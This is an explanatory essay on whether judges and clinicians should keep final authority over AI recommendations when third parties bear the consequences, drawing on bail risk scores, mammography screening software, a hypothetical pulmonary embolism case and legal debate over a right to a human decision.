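# Human final authority and AI recommendations in decisions that affect third parties

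## What a human final say means and whom it affects

Software now advises people who make decisions in courts, hospitals and welfare offices. A person has *final authority*, or the final say, if they can settle the matter regardless of what any other person or system advises. An *AI recommender* is a system that gives such advice, and it can be as simple as a checklist of points or as complex as a language model. The dispute over final authority concerns cases where the person disagrees with the recommendation, and it is strongest when someone else bears the consequences.

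A bail judge may have a few minutes to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and may want to release the defendant despite a high risk score and advice to detain. A similar situation arose in *State v. Baker* (2017), where a trial judge departed from a recommendation of detention without writing down why. The Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the case back for the reasons.

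A radiologist may read a screening mammogram as normal and then receive a software alert marking a suspicious region. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how often this happened at 12 German screening sites. Some of its authors work for Vara, which makes the software. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. Accepting an alert was *deference*, because the radiologist adopted the advice in place of a contrary judgment already made. Rejecting one was an *override*, a human decision that goes against the recommendation.

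### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

A driver who ignores a navigation app and gets stuck in traffic is responsible for the delay, and other people have little standing to complain. The judge and the radiologist, by contrast, each decide for an *affected third party*, a person who bears the consequences of a decision but neither makes it nor advises on it.

Patients usually keep some power to decide. A woman recalled by the clinic can decline the biopsy or ask for a second opinion. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, treat this authority as something no clinician or system can take over. In their example, a model predicts a 20% risk of dying around the time of an operation. That prediction alone cannot show that the operation is a bad idea, because that also depends on the risk of not operating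 and on what the patient values.

A defendant can argue through a lawyer but cannot refuse the outcome of a bail hearing. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before trial. The possible victim of a crime by a released defendant has even less say, because nobody knows at the time of the hearing who that person is.

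Patient consent also covers less than it first appears to. If the radiologist dismisses the alert and no colleague objects, the woman gets a normal result and has nothing to accept or refuse. Even when a patient is told about a finding, Ankolekar (2026) points out that a clinician who has already deferred to the software may be passing on its conclusion rather than an independent assessment. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes work on human oversight for focusing on the professional who uses the system, and asks instead whether the person subject to the decision can still understand and question it.

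### From inputs to a recommendation

Most recommenders of this kind take in recorded facts (the inputs), turn them into a probability or a score, compare the result with a cut-off (the *threshold*), and give the advice attached to whichever side the result falls on.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used American tool for pretrial decisions. According to *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, an organisation that guides courts in using the tool, the PSA uses nine factors, including age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. Points for these factors produce a score from 1 to 6 for failing to appear in court, another for new arrests, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local policy called the release conditions matrix then matches the scores to conditions of release. In a 2017 case file from New Jersey Courts, a defendant scored 6 for new criminal activity and 5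 for failure to appear and had the violence flag, and the recommendation was custody.

Under the version of Kentucky's older checklist in force from March 2011, a defendant got 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending, 2 for an earlier failure to appear, 2 for a prior misdemeanour conviction and 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. These added up to 13, the top of the "moderate" band. One more point, for having no verified means of support, raised the score to 14, which was "high". Judges were told only the band. From June 2011 a state law recommended release without money bail for low and moderate scores and made no recommendation for high ones, so that one point determined whether the judge received a recommendation.

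Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, stresses that a recommendation is a policy choice added to a prediction. Kentucky's legislature chose to recommend leniency for scores below 14, a line the statistics did not dictate. About 90% of cases fell below that line, yet judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32%. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. New Jersey's advice also combines prediction with policy. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts that the matrix should never include detention or money bail, so a recommendation to detain comes from local policy. *Directive #08-22*, from the New Jersey courts, records a statutory amendment that requires pretrial officers to recommend "no release" for certain gun charges. A judge who overrides that advice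 may still agree with the prediction.

### Errors, thresholds and AUC

A *false positive* predicts or finds something that is not so, and a *false negative* misses something that is. If the judge follows the advice, a false positive can mean jail for someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, and a false negative can mean release for someone who goes on to hurt somebody. Lowering the threshold for high risk produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that data cannot settle whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk, because the answer depends on how bad each kind of error is.

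*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial software that scored 22,673 Swiss mammograms from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 23, the software flagged 18.6% of them. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real cancers flagged, was 83.8%, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy women left unflagged, was 81.8%. Because cancer is rare among women at screening, most flags were false: roughly 4,200 flags contained 109 cancers, or about one in 39. A radiologist who sees no cancer on a scan flagged at that threshold will usually be right. The German alerts came from a much stricter setting, which only 1.5% of examinations triggered, and nearly one accepted alert in five led to a cancer diagnosis. A flag therefore means little to someone who does not know the threshold. The best threshold also differed by X-ray machine in the Swiss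 data, from 16 on one model to 37 on another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system also needed its threshold reset when 12 British sites tried it out.

Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold. Plain accuracy will not do, because if 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right 95% of the time. The usual choice is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". Draw at random one person for whom the event happens and one for whom it does not, and call their scores *s*₁ and *s*₀. Then

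AUC = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀).

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a case where the predicted outcome occurs than to one where it doesn't, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools rank roughly three in ten such pairs the wrong way round.

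A risk score is better than chance but far from certain. That alone doesn't show that a judge who disagrees with it is right, because the judge's own error rate may be worse. In the British data on Google's system, which counted cancers that surfaced over 39 months of follow-up, the first human reader caught 43.7% of cancers with a specificity of 95.2%, while the software caught 54.1% with a specificity of 94.3%.

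The two settings also differ in which mistakes can be discovered. When a woman is recalled, further tests usually show whether the alarm was false. But a jailed defendant has no chance to miss court, so nobody learns whether release would have gone well. McKay notes that this may make judges harsher, since only a lenient decision can visibly go wrong.

### The range of arrangements

"Human in the loop" covers very different setups. Albright orders them by how much they rely on the algorithm: no algorithmic information, a prediction alone, a prediction with a recommendation, and a rule that dictates the outcome. In June 2011, Kentucky moved from giving judges a prediction alone to adding a recommendation. Judges could still override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the telephone.

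In other systems, overriding a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. Under the *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021), a court that departs from the risk assessment's recommendation must explain why in its release order. The judge keeps the final say, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in a 2018 decision published by New Jersey Courts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes asking for a documented reason for agreement as well, to make the work more equal.

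Adding a second human reader also changes who has the final say. In the German screening programme, two radiologists read every scan independently. If either is suspicious, both meet a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides on recall. Neither reader can therefore order a recall or dismiss the other's suspicion alone.

In the most automated arrangement, the software makes the final decision. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that a European certification of September 2026 lets Vara's software issue reports on normal breast screens without a radiologist's review. The earlier German study gives some idea of what human readers had been adding. In the AI group, 8,032 examinations that the software had tagged as normal still went to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses.

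Some newer tools are hard to place on any such scale because they give the user a draft to edit instead of a number to weigh. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes software from Aidoc that writes a preliminary report on a chest X-ray for a radiologist to edit. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but is not an approval.

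Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make a distinction that applies across the whole range. A human can be a gate, whose approval is required before anything happens, or a switch, who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. The distinction matters most when the human is busy or inattentive, because the case waits if the human is a gate, but the machine's output takes effect if the human is a switch.

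### Formal authority and actual influence

A person can have the power to decide without affecting the outcome. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate even when it has become routine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight. This is called *nominal oversight*, where a human formally decides but almost never changes the result. Common causes include workload and workplaces where overriding the AI slows people down and managers measure speed.

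Recommendations can influence decisions even when formal authority does not change. Kentucky's judges had the same power after June 2011 as before, and the scores did not change, yet Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Her explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior. In medicine, Leivaditis and colleagues warn that a score can become an unspoken veto when "high risk" turns into "not a candidate" without anyone having decided that.

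*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, can also turn advice into control. Experiments with clinicians have found it repeatedly, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign of it so far among judges. People can also wrongly reject advice. Leivaditis and colleagues say that a surgeon who keeps ignoring a well-validated model without good reason may be acting as irresponsibly as one who follows it blindly.

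The main practical reason for keeping a human in charge is *private information*, which *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) defines as characteristics available to the human decision-maker but not to the algorithm. A 2017 New Jersey appeal decision gives an example. The trial judge had apparently given weight to a defendant's low scores, but the scores took no account of the several years the defendant had spent confined in a juvenile facility. The missing fact counted against release, so private information does not always favour the defendant. A judge may also be influenced by things that are not informative, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

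### What disagreement brings into view

*Discretion* is the room a role gives its holder to decide by judgment instead of by rule. When the judge's assessment was the only one available, respecting that discretion was hard to distinguish from looking after the people affected, because nobody could show that a different decision had been on offer for a particular defendant. Professionals do disagree. Appeal courts reverse trial judges, and *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* documents how screening readers in England differ over the same scans. But a second human opinion is expensive, whereas a recommender can supply one in every case. We can then ask whether each override helped the person affected and, if it did not, whether the professional should have the last word.

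Angelova and colleagues distinguish a judge who thinks the algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk is wrong from one who accepts the estimate but wants to release more people. Outcomes can show that the first judge is mistaken, but they can't settle the second judge's disagreement, which is about where to set the threshold for release when weighing a defendant's liberty against other people's safety.

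When a human and an AI disagree, either may be right. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, the software was correct in about 55% of its disagreements with consultant radiologists and 67% of those with junior residents. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, by contrast, the software's output differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 scans, and a specialist who reviewed those cases agreed with the original report in all but two, though that specialist was also a radiologist.

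## Moral arguments over who should prevail when they disagree

Being right more often does not settle who should have the last word. A patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon and every model recommends, and most people think the surgeon must respect the refusal even if it is a mistake. Professionals who want the final say over AI often appeal to autonomy too. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, want clinicians to have "full professional autonomy" over what algorithms advise, but the patient bears the consequences when a clinician makes a mistake.

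### Autonomy and the harm principle

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of a right to choose badly. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may force an adult to act, or stop them from acting, only to prevent harm to other people. This is the *harm principle*. Mill thought people usually know their own circumstances better than outsiders do and care more about how their lives go. He also valued choosing for oneself as part of living well.

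None of this helps a judge who wants to override a risk score. The judge does not know the defendant's life firsthand, will not be the one jailed, and is not pursuing a personal life plan by setting bail. A wrong decision harms the defendant or a later victim, and Mill allowed society to prevent harm to others. In the same book, he wrote that people should be free to do as they like in their own concerns but not when they act for someone else, and that the state should watch closely over any power it lets one person hold over another.

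A professional might appeal to conscience. A doctor who believes that a drug will kill her patient has a good reason not to give it, even if a model recommends it. But conscience only supports her stepping aside. It gives her no right to decide the matter by keeping the patient from getting the drug from a colleague. Judges can appeal to their independence, which lets them ignore a governor who telephones about a case. But that independence exists for the sake of the people in court, and it isn't meant to shield judges from evidence that they keep getting decisions wrong.

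### Discretion as a trust

Mill also described the alternative in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). While discussing how people should vote, he called power over others "morally, in the fullest force of the term, a trust". A trustee who manages money for a child is free to choose investments, but only for the child's benefit, and a court can remove the trustee for managing it badly. On this view, a judge's or doctor's discretion lasts only while it serves the people it affects.

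In medicine, Omeljančiuk and colleagues build on the work of the physician and ethicist Edmund Pellegrino, who held that clinicians publicly promise to use their specialised knowledge only to heal the patient. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* calls the clinician a *fiduciary*, someone with a duty to act in another's interests. This duty can limit professional freedom. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that when evidence shows that a tool reduces error, a clinician who unjustifiably refuses to use it fails in a professional responsibility.

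The trust view is harder to apply in court than in medicine. A doctor usually serves one patient, but a bail judge has duties to both the defendant and the people the defendant might hurt, whose interests may conflict. Treating the judge as a trustee rules out decisions based on pride, convenience or the next election, but it provides no way to determine how many needless weeks in jail are worth one prevented assault.

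A trustee's discretion must also leave room for error, because someone who may only decide correctly has no real choice. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, makes a similar point about machines. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, so we accept that they will sometimes convict an innocent person. One error therefore does not show that a system is bad. Judges deserve the same allowance, so a single bad override proves little. But if overrides of a certain kind leave defendants and the public worse off year after year, the trust view gives no reason to protect those overrides.

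"Worse off" can mean more than subject to more errors. People may also benefit from hearing reasons, having a chance to speak, or having someone who must answer to them. Much of the moral dispute is about whether those benefits are real and whether they require a human with the final say.

### Deference, overruling and a second opinion

Philosophers of medicine have mostly asked what a clinician should do when an AI system's recommendation differs from her own plan. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) sort the answers into three groups: defer to the system, overrule it, or ask another human.

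The argument for deferring to the AI rests on accuracy. If a system errs less often than the clinician on cases of this kind, and she cannot tell which of them is wrong in a given case, following the system will produce fewer mistakes over many patients. Pozzi and colleagues quote Bjerring and Busch (2021), who hold that a practitioner who honours her "epistemic obligation", meaning her duty to believe what the evidence best supports, will align her verdict with a superior system's. Bjerring and Busch are uneasy about this because they think it would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. They also accept that a clinician's know-how may sometimes excuse her for departing from the system's advice.

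Grote and Berens (2020) consider a more evenly matched case, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, they treat this as *peer disagreement*, a disagreement between two equally competent parties about a claim in their field. They think deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable, since it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. They add that the dermatologist will struggle to decide how much weight to give the algorithm without knowing how it reached its answer.

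*When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that a colleague, unlike an algorithm, has examined the patient, knows the clinical question and can explain an opinion. Doctors ask colleagues when they are in doubt, whereas software gives its output on every case. A model's mistakes can also affect a whole subgroup of patients at every hospital that uses it, while a colleague's are individual. The paper also claims that a model's performance across a test population implies nothing about an individual, which goes too far. If nine in ten of a tool's warnings about similar patients have proved correct, a doctor who knows nothing else should take the next warning seriously.

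Clinicians disagree about what role AI plays in their decisions. For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, most of them in Australia and New Zealand. Some saw AI as an expert guide for beginners, and others as a check to consult after deciding. It served as a real second opinion only in a few unclear cases. The clinicians also said that inexperienced clinicians have the most to gain from the advice but are least able to notice when it is wrong, while experienced ones mostly used it to reassure themselves about decisions they had already made.

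The case for letting a human overrule the AI draws on *meaningful human control*, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), whom Pozzi and colleagues quote, want human operators to "ultimately remain in control of, and thus morally responsible for" the relevant decisions. The argument is that someone should answer for a harmful decision, and that it is fair to blame only a person who could have decided otherwise. Without such a person, there may be a responsibility gap. Pozzi and colleagues note that, on a fuller version of the idea, a human should step in when the system fails to reflect the moral reasons of the people it affects, rather than at every disagreement.

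Omeljančiuk and colleagues turn meaningful human control into five requirements for medicine: clinical judgment comes first, nobody forces clinicians to automate, systems are traceable and explainable, patients know about the AI, and clinicians keep their authority. Their argument uses Pellegrino's three questions about what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They say AI can help with diagnosis and with listing treatments, but deciding what should be done takes practical wisdom and a moral agent. Their conclusion that AI cannot be "epistemically superior" to clinical reasoning does not follow, because a machine may be better at working out what is wrong even if only a person can decide what should be done.

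Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the physician in charge must get a second opinion from another physician if the AI's diagnosis contradicts their own. Pozzi and colleagues explain that this is because two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility as equals, which Kempt and Nagel think a doctor and an AI system cannot do. The consensus conference in German breast screening takes a similar approach.

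### The pulmonary embolism case

Pozzi and colleagues test these rules on a hypothetical case they wrote with clinical experts' help. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries. Untreated acute pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, and doctors usually treat it with blood thinners. But very small clots may not need treatment, blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and clinical guidelines give no firm answer for a patient like this.

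The hospital uses PE-TER, an imaginary system that performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for five years. It recommends a full dose of blood thinner, which worked best for comparable patients who were stable. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and watch the patient closely. The patient looks stable to her and is worried about blood thinners after bad experiences with them.

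If Parker defers, the patient gets the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues object that Parker and PE-TER have different evidence. Parker has seen and spoken to the patient, and PE-TER can compare the scan and records with far more past patients than she can remember. Each might catch errors the other makes. They also object that researchers often exaggerate how well medical AI performs, but this objection is weakening. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary by physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who defend the doctor's role while accepting that AI already matches or beats doctors at some diagnostic tasks.

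The point about missing evidence would hold even if PE-TER were excellent. It weakens only as systems take in more of what the doctor sees and hears. But Pozzi and colleagues think that the more kinds of evidence PE-TER can use, the harder it becomes for Parker to tell which of them led to the recommendation.

If Parker overrules the system, the patient gets monitoring and no drug. Pozzi and colleagues object to guidelines that tell humans to overrule AI "when necessary" without saying when that is. Under such guidelines, a doctor who merely dislikes software could reject good advice. Their example of the danger is a 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They concede that researchers have hardly studied patients harmed when a doctor overruled a correct AI. The objection is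 fair to vague guidelines but is a weaker objection to meaningful human control, because a hospital can give Parker the power to override and also tell her to use it rarely.

Calling a second physician takes time, and treatment for a dangerous clot works only if it comes quickly. The new doctor might also suggest a third treatment, or miss the same things Parker does. Pozzi and colleagues add that Kempt and Nagel's rule requires a check only when doctor and system disagree, although both may make the same mistake. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that such "false confirmation" errors occur in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are.

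Pozzi and colleagues recommend that Parker work out why she and PE-TER disagree before trying to resolve it. Their judgments may rest on different evidence, give the same evidence different weight, or aim to avoid different outcomes. In this case both judgments are cautious, PE-TER's about the clot and Parker's about bleeding. Parker might then choose a short course of blood thinner, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. She could also repeat a test, look for more evidence or refer the patient to a specialist. Pozzi and colleagues advise against using a single procedure for all disagreements, because the causes vary too much.

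This is good advice about how to think, but it does not remove the question of who decides. Parker still picks the treatment after reflecting, so the proposal leaves final authority with the clinician. Repeating tests and calling specialists also takes time, which was the complaint against a second opinion. And a short course is not right just because it lies between the two recommendations, since any blood thinner adds risk without benefit if the clot is harmless, and a short course may be too little if the clot is dangerous.

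Other papers try to give clinicians something closer to a procedure. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* treats disagreement as a signal to check the inputs, the evidence, what the system left out and whether its makers intended it for this use, and then to try another method or get a second opinion if the stakes justify it. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians write down their justification for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it, and that they have some reason for accepting it other than that the system gave it. This would at least catch some cases in which the clinician and the system make the same mistake.

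### Answering for the outcome

Parsons and Rodman, in their commentary of October 2026, give a different reason for keeping the doctor in charge. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Clinical trials study some kinds of people more than others, and real patients often have several illnesses, awkward circumstances or goals that no trial measured. So they argue that good doctors often depart from the answer that looks right on paper, and that a person has to be accountable when that happens. They think that a clinician who will have to answer for the decision, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They add that the clinician owns the decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in how it turns out.

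That condition rules out nominal oversight, since a doctor who signs whatever the software produces does not own the result in their sense. But Parker will answer for the patient's treatment whether she follows PE-TER or overrides it, so accountability is a reason to have a doctor in her role, not a reason to prefer her first opinion to PE-TER's recommendation.

Having to answer for a decision does not always improve it. Elected judges answer to voters, who mostly see the mistakes judges make by being too lenient. This may be why these judges were more likely to follow advice to detain when an election was near. Accountability protects an affected third party only if the decision-maker answers to that person, or to someone who can see mistakes of both leniency and harshness. A doctor who will see her patient again next month comes closer to meeting that condition than a judge does.

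### A right to a human decision

Because defendants cannot choose another court the way patients can often choose another doctor, much of the debate in law is about what people subject to a decision may demand. Huq recounts how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Cases like hers suggest that people should have a right to a human decision, and European data protection law contains a version of that right. Shany (2023) treats it as a candidate for a new human right and compares the arguments for it with those that helped earlier rights gain recognition.

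Huq rejects each of the moral arguments for such a right as a general basis for it. He writes about fully automated decisions, but most of what he says is also relevant to a judge who wants to depart from a recommendation.

One argument for human authority is that the state owes people reasons for its decisions. Huq quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who calls giving reasons "a way of showing respect for the subject". Huq replies that officials often act without a proper explanation, as when police stop people in the street, the Supreme Court declines to hear cases, or legislatures pass laws. He adds that designers build reasons into an algorithm when they choose its data and goal.

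These comparisons work poorly for bail. A street stop is usually short and a statute applies to everyone, whereas detention may put one defendant in jail for months. The designers' reasons explain why a tool counts missed court dates, but not whether this defendant missed one because she was in hospital. But human judges do not always give reasons either. In *State v. Baker*, the judge had failed to write them down.

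A human signature on a decision may not ensure that there are good reasons for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee reviews each draft and signs it if they agree. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would still get a signed ruling with reasons, but a referee with five minutes has little time to check whether the reasons are good.

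Another argument for human judges is that they can show mercy, which Huq defines as an official's use of discretion to soften a consequence that the law would otherwise impose. He answers that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it cannot support a right to a human decision. A defender of human judges can still say that a decent court needs someone who is able to show mercy, even if no particular defendant can demand it. Huq notes that an official could sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has decided, which would keep mercy possible without giving the official the first decision. In bail cases, mercy toward a dangerous defendant also puts other people's safety at risk.

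A third argument concerns *legitimacy*, the state's moral standing to be obeyed. On one version, citizens owe obedience only to a system that lets them take part, as equals, in decisions about themselves. Huq does not find this convincing, but admits that he has no complete answer to it. A more practical version draws on research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, which links being heard by an official to obeying the law afterwards. Huq points out that other researchers have challenged the evidence. Even if the evidence holds up, it supports giving people a hearing more directly than giving a human the final say. A defendant could speak to a person whose notes go into a system that decides, but the defendant probably would not feel heard, since the listener could not change anything.

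People also object that a machine treats them as a statistic and not as an equal. Huq doubts that human officials do better, especially in crowded courts and benefits offices. An official may judge a person in a few minutes, discuss their failings in public, and dislike them. Some people might prefer something impersonal. Huq is right that a human decision does not guarantee dignity, but what people prefer is an empirical question that surveys and experiments have begun to answer.

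Huq concedes more to one part of this objection. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time, and its owner, who is out, believes for that reason that it is blue now. A friend who walks past sees that it is blue. Both are probably right, but if the screen had been red, the friend would have noticed and the owner would still have believed it was blue. Evidence like the owner's is a bad basis for punishing someone for a past act, because it would be the same if the person were innocent. It also weakens deterrence, since people gain nothing by behaving well if doing so doesn't change the evidence against them.

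But a bail decision is largely a prediction, and a judge, like a machine, must base it on how similar people have behaved. The laptop example is therefore a stronger argument against a machine that finds people guilty than against a risk score. Huq adds that machines can use facts about the individual and that humans often rely on generalisations, so the difference between human and machine judgment is less clear than the objection implies.

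Not everyone accepts his comparison of flawed humans with improvable machines. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue against the idea that human judgment is so bad that adding or substituting a machine must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which they doubt algorithms can handle. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend a right to challenge an AI decision, modelled on the procedures that courts already require. Such a right would have helped Catherine Taylor, who needed someone to correct the first decision but did not need a human to make it.

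### Consistency and accuracy

Huq thinks stories like Taylor's mislead because they show only the errors that a human reviewer corrects. Reviewers also introduce errors, but nobody tells stories about the people who would have got the right answer from the machine. He cares instead about the total number of wrong decisions and how they are distributed across the population.

His main example is federal sentencing. The federal guidelines work as a simple algorithm, and judges had to follow them until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Huq cites research by Crystal Yang which found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant who happened to draw a harsh judge could receive six extra months. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. Huq acknowledges that the mandatory guidelines had faults, and that nobody can call a difference in sentences unjustified without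 some view of what punishment is for.

Consistency matters because people in similar situations have a claim to similar treatment. Which judge happens to hear a case is no reason to jail one defendant six months longer than another, and it would be hard to explain the extra time to the person serving it. But the value of consistency depends on the rule being applied. A shared model that overrates the risk of some group will do so in every courtroom, whereas a group of judges will at least disagree about that risk.

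Huq argues that human review has drawbacks even if a state limits it to people who lose. The people who ask for review may be those with money or education rather than those with the best information. Some will be honest Catherine Taylors, and others, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, will have lost correctly and hope to win anyway. The reviewer will struggle to tell them apart. Reversing a correct decision can also harm other people. A released defendant may commit a violent crime that detention would have prevented, or a benefit may go to someone who does not qualify instead of someone in need. People who argue for a human decision often consider only the person who asks for one, so Huq's point about harm to others is an important correction.

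Huq wants the state to test and improve its tools instead of offering individual review. He proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese agrees and predicts that people may one day demand machine decisions as their right. But audits are slow. They may protect next year's applicants, but they would come too late for Taylor, who needed somewhere to live. A government can audit the tool and also hear her complaint.

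Huq's case against human review rests on evidence that it usually adds more errors than it removes. That balance can change with the setting and the tool, and the records of bail judges are a better guide to bail than to sentencing. Even if defendants have no right to a human decision, as he argues, a legislature may choose to keep judges in charge for other reasons. He also limits his claim to decisions that officials make in large numbers, with enough past data to learn from, and he regards current tools as unsuited to moral reasoning. Coglianese likewise reads him as leaving fundamental choices about values to humans.

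### Facts and values

Some disagreements are about what will happen. Parker may think that the clot will dissolve by itself, or a judge may think that a defendant will come back to court. If the system has a better track record on such predictions, the human has good reason to defer to it unless they can point to something it has missed. This can include information that only the human has, but a general feeling that the case is unusual is not enough.

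Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast, because better prediction gives a system no authority over values. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* notes that a system may favour different outcomes when prompted to take the perspective of an insurer, a hospital, a doctor or a patient, although the clinical facts are the same. The prediction does not determine which perspective to take. Even if PE-TER could calculate the exact chances of a fatal clot and a fatal bleed, Parker would still have to ask how the patient feels about each. Similarly, however good the forecast, someone would still have to judge whether it is acceptable to jail people who would have done no harm in order to stop one who would.

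It does not follow that the professional has that authority. Parker knows a great deal about clots, but her training gives her no special insight into how much a stranger should fear a haemorrhage. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that patients cannot reasonably arbitrate between rival experts when they are unable to assess either. That is a good reason not to ask the patient whether PE-TER or Parker reads the scan better, but the patient can still say which outcome would be worse to live with. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, leave open whether doctors should tell patients that the AI disagreed. If the disagreement depends on the patient's priorities, the doctor should tell them, because the patient is the one entitled to settle it.

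An AI system might also learn a patient's values well enough to predict their choice of treatment more accurately than the doctor can. That prediction would be useful evidence if the patient were unconscious, but it has no authority if the patient is awake. The patient's choice counts because it is the patient's life, whether or not a model could have predicted that choice.

Unlike a patient deciding about their own treatment, a defendant seeking bail cannot decide how much risk the public should bear, and the possible victims are unknown. In a democracy, that choice belongs first to the legislature, and the judge's values matter only where the law leaves discretion. Neither a judge who thinks the law too harsh nor a software company has the right to replace it with a private policy.

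A judge may also describe a mistake about risk as a difference in values, and the pattern of decisions can help expose this. A judge who accepts the risk scores but cares more about liberty should release defendants up to a higher level of risk than the recommendation allows, and do so fairly consistently. If the judge instead releases some high-risk defendants while jailing lower-risk ones on similar charges, caring more about liberty cannot explain the pattern. The judge must be relying on something else about those defendants, which could be private information or an error.

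In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued in public about handing decisions over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic staff expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. The report quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he has also said that humans should stay in charge of many matters even if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected any "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should have agency over the future. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender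 human free will, and said that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction is useful but does not settle who should decide bail, which is both a routine task and an act of government.

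## How to calculate whether overriding helps those affected

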